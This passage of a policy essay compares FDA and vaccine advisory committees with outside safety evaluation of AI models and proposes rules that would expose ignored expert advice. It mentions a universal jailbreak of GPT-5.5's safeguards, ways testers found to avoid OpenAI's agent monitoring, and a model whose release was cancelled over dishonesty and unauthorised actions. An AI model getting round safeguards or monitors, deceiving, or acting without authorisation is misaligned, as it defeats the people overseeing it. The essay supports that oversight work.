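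Three committee members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim. Knopman had been unable to take part in the November meeting, according to Fierce Biotech's *AdComm exodus*, but had called the evidence of a benefit "terribly weak". Kesselheim, who later worked on the count of FDA votes from 2010 to 2021, wrote that the FDA had given the committee different criteria from those it used to explain the approval, and had worded some questions in a way that seemed to favour the drug.

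The FDA replied that the benefits outweighed the risks. People with a fatal disease may well accept a drug that might not work, and weighing that is an official's job. The agency could have told the public that its advisers found the evidence too weak, that it was approving the drug anyway, and why. Instead, it changed the standard after the vote, so the committee had answered a question that no longer determined approval. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the follow-up trial that might have shown who was right.

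An AI company could do the same without anyone intending to mislead. The hypothetical head of releases might ask the virologist whether the model was dangerous with its filters off. If she said yes, he might release it anyway, relying on filters she had never tested.

### Replacing the experts

An overseer with the power to dismiss an expert committee can do that instead of overruling it. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

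The health department's announcement (HHS, 2025) gave two main reasons for replacing the committee's members. The first was public trust, which Kennedy said required advice free of conflicts of interest. He accused the committee of being a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". The second was political control, because the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, and the new government could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

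The former members replied in a medical journal with *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices at a Crossroads* (2025), warning that the upheaval could make vaccines harder to get. They said that members agree to continuing ethics checks and disclosure, and that the people Kennedy dismissed already had the independence he wanted from their successors (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Ousted ACIP members fire back at RFK Jr.'s 'destabilizing' decisions*). They also argued that the dismissals, made in a single day, had cost the programme decades of accumulated knowledge, as ABC News' *CDC vaccine advisers who were removed from committee by RFK Jr* (2025) reported. Public institutes struggle to keep this kind of tacit knowledge.

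Before Kennedy cleared out his panel, Michael Regan, the Biden administration's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), dismissed the members of two scientific advisory panels in 2021, saying the previous administration had skewed their membership. New governments have a claim to choose who advises them. But because the committee's recommendations did not bind the CDC, Kennedy could have kept the committee, rejected its advice and given his reasons. The public could then have compared his reasons with the experts'. When an overseer has picked the whole panel, its agreement with him is little evidence that he is right.

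In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that the new appointments to the vaccine advisory panel probably broke federal law, which requires such panels to be balanced. He called some of the new members "distinctly unqualified", blocked 13 of them from serving, and set aside the panel's votes, including one that weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. He also halted a cut in the number of recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, as CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy* reports.

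The government appealed only against the ruling on appointments. According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), some appeal judges doubted at a hearing on 6 October that Murphy had justified that part of his order. The committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The ruling had stopped the secretary from relying on his chosen experts, but the country still had no working committee. The same dispute could arise over the EU's scientific panel on AI, whose members' terms all end at once.

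### What AI developers did with findings

The table lists cases where both what specialists found and what the developer did next are public. The entry on ChatGPT Agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, comes from an account OpenAI published in September 2025.

| Subject | Who found what | When | What the developer did | Were reasons published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Outside assessors, including METR, found gaps in OpenAI's worst-case experiments | Before release | Changed the experiments and adopted some recommendations | Yes, including for advice it rejected |
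| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI found two security flaws | After release | Fixed both within one business day | Yes, in OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, March 2026 | METR found several weaknesses | During internal use | Fixed one in less than a day | METR published an account |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI found a way around the safeguards | Before release | Changed the safeguards and released the model | In part; AISI could not check the final version |
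| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own staff found dishonesty and unauthorised actions | Before release | Cancelled the release | Yes, briefly |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, October 2026 | METR and Redwood Research found ways to avoid it, and training that it did not cover | During internal use | Extended it to all reinforcement learning runs | OpenAI described the new coverage |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | METR found the evidence inadequate | During internal and public use | Unclear | METR published its review |

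Developers act on some outside findings, often quickly. They responded fastest to specific flaws, such as a setting that let an agent avoid monitoring. An engineer can fix a flaw like that in an afternoon, and the company has little reason to leave it unfixed. If experts conclude that the company's evidence is too weak to show its models are safe, the company would need months of work to respond and might have to pause in the meantime.

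The only finding in the table that stopped a release came from the developer's own staff. This does not prove that developers trust insiders more, because outsiders usually get access late, after the company has set a release date, and most of them are looking for flaws to repair. Still, the table has no example of voluntary outside testing keeping a dangerous model off the market.

The October case came closest to producing a broad change. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. When they began, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also from October, OpenAI wrote that it now monitors every such run, along with evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have already planned some of this, but outsiders had at least identified the gap.

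### Who should have judged GPT-5.5?

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI rated the best model in the world at individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld a similarly capable model, Mythos, from the general public. OpenAI instead relied on safeguards that block dangerous requests from ordinary users but allow some from people it has vetted.

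AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards before release. Within six hours, its specialists found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it then fixed the problem, and that separate outside testing confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that final version.

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. He accepts that the new safeguards may have been sound and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans accounts. But he objects that no developer should make the final decision about a model this dangerous, and that testing has limited value if the company does not have to act on the results.

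OpenAI could answer that the system worked, since AISI found a flaw and the company says it fixed the flaw before the public could use the model. AISI has also never claimed that it can certify a model. In its early account of its work, it described the science as too immature for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Because AISI cannot promise that a model is safe, it has a weak claim to the final decision.

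But checking whether a known jailbreak still works is much easier than certifying that a model is safe, and the people who found the jailbreak are best placed to check. OpenAI could have promised not to release the model until AISI had tested the repair. If the specialists had again jailbroken the model within hours, that would have been a strong reason to delay. If they had failed, OpenAI would have had better support for its claim than its own statement, though not proof, since a different attack might still have worked. A voluntary agreement could give AISI the right to retest, which would be a smaller step than giving it a veto.

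### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR published a review of the section making this claim on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

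That distinction matters because if a model is safe only because it is weak, its successor may not be safe, whereas good safeguards might still work. An executive who read only that METR agreed would carry on as before, but one who read the reasons would want stronger safeguards before the next large improvement in capability.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the available methods would have revealed a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have had only the more favorable evidence.

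It is unclear what Anthropic has changed in response to METR's review. The company announced a delay to its next large training run in November, but the timing does not show that the review influenced the decision. Anthropic deserves some credit for continuing to invite criticism. METR lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, the latest on the dangers of automating AI research. If Anthropic replied to each of METR's criticisms, saying what it would fix and by when, outsiders could better judge whether the next review should be more favorable than the last.

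### The advice that nobody hears about

The cases in the table are not a representative sample, because companies have more reason to publicize the flaws they fix than the warnings they ignore.

If outside testers make 100 recommendations and the company accepts 50, but the public hears about only 45 of the accepted ones and five of the rejected ones, the company appears to take 90% of the advice it gets when it takes half. Evaluators can also make a company seem less receptive than it is by publicising their disputes, as Apollo did, but only if their contracts let them.

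Many contracts have not let testers speak freely about their findings. OpenAI's older contracts gave it control over what testers published and classed the testers' own work as confidential. One of them lifted most of the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would be about twelve releases out of date. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, but a tester could reach any conclusion and still be unable to tell the public that the company had ignored it.

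Even when a company discloses that it took expert advice, it can be hard to tell what effect the advice had. OpenAI asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request, and to score how much the models would help a novice. It included the exercise in its release assessment but has not said what scores would have changed the decision. OpenAI also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, but its account of outside testing gives no example of the council opposing a product.

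OpenAI did much better with gpt-oss. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others, and METR published its own account of the recommendations and the company's follow-up. If developers reported this much for every outside assessment, researchers could calculate how often they follow expert advice, as researchers have done for the FDA.

### Three rules that could expose ignored advice

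The mildest rule requires decision-makers to reply to experts in writing. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the EPA must explain any important difference between an air-quality standard it proposes and the recommendations of its scientific committee. In 2006 the agency kept the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 2009 because the EPA had not explained it adequately, and in 2012 the agency lowered the limit to 12.

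A new president had taken office by then, so the duty to explain may not have been the only reason for the outcome. But it gave the court an explanation to examine, and the court had the power to reject a poor one. An AI company under a voluntary duty could reply only that it had "carefully considered" a warning. For GPT-5.5, a useful reply would have described the repair and explained why the release could not wait for AISI to test the repair.

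Publishing votes and dissents goes further, because outsiders can learn what the experts thought without relying on the decision-maker's summary. American law generally requires the FDA's advisory committees to meet in public, so researchers could count the votes and the public could see that the committee had voted against aducanumab. The IBM Center for The Business of Government argues that independent advice in a public forum can strengthen trust in an agency. Public advice can also embarrass an agency that rejects it. The FDA approved aducanumab anyway, but the publicity helped bring about a congressional investigation.

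The experts may become more cautious if their dissents are published, as members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee did after it agreed to release transcripts. A detailed dissent about a jailbreak could also teach people how to use it, a security problem that drug regulation mostly lacks. A company could publish the vote and a short statement from each side while keeping the technique secret. Where details are withheld, Apollo could use its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

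Under the strongest rule, the experts' finding takes effect unless a named person overrules it and gives reasons. NASA's technical authorities work this way within the agency, and American trade law has a similar rule. When the International Trade Commission, an expert federal agency, bans imports that infringe a patent, the ban stands unless the president disapproves it on policy grounds within 60 days. In 2013 the Obama administration overturned a ban on some older Apple products, the first such disapproval since 1987, and published a letter explaining why.

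That record suggests that overseers seldom overrule a finding when they have to do it openly. It does not show that the commission's decisions were right, and patents are very different from AI safety. A binding default also gives the experts' mistakes more force. For AI, everyone would need to agree on the trigger before testing, or the two sides would argue about whether a finding was serious enough to count. AISI has worked on defining in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. A rule for GPT-5.5 might have blocked release after a universal jailbreak was found within a day's work, until the finder had tested the repair. OpenAI's chief executive could still have released the model, but only by signing a public statement that AISI had not checked the repair.

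A weakness of all three rules is that they apply only when somebody has asked the experts. The more a negative finding would hurt decision-makers, the more reason they have not to ask. The FDA's use of its committees fell even though their votes never bound it. A developer that faced a binding default could stop inviting AISI. The Clean Air Act avoids this problem by requiring the scientific committee to review the standards every five years, whether or not the EPA wants its opinion. From 2028, Illinois will similarly require large AI developers to have an audit every year, although the developers will still choose the auditor.
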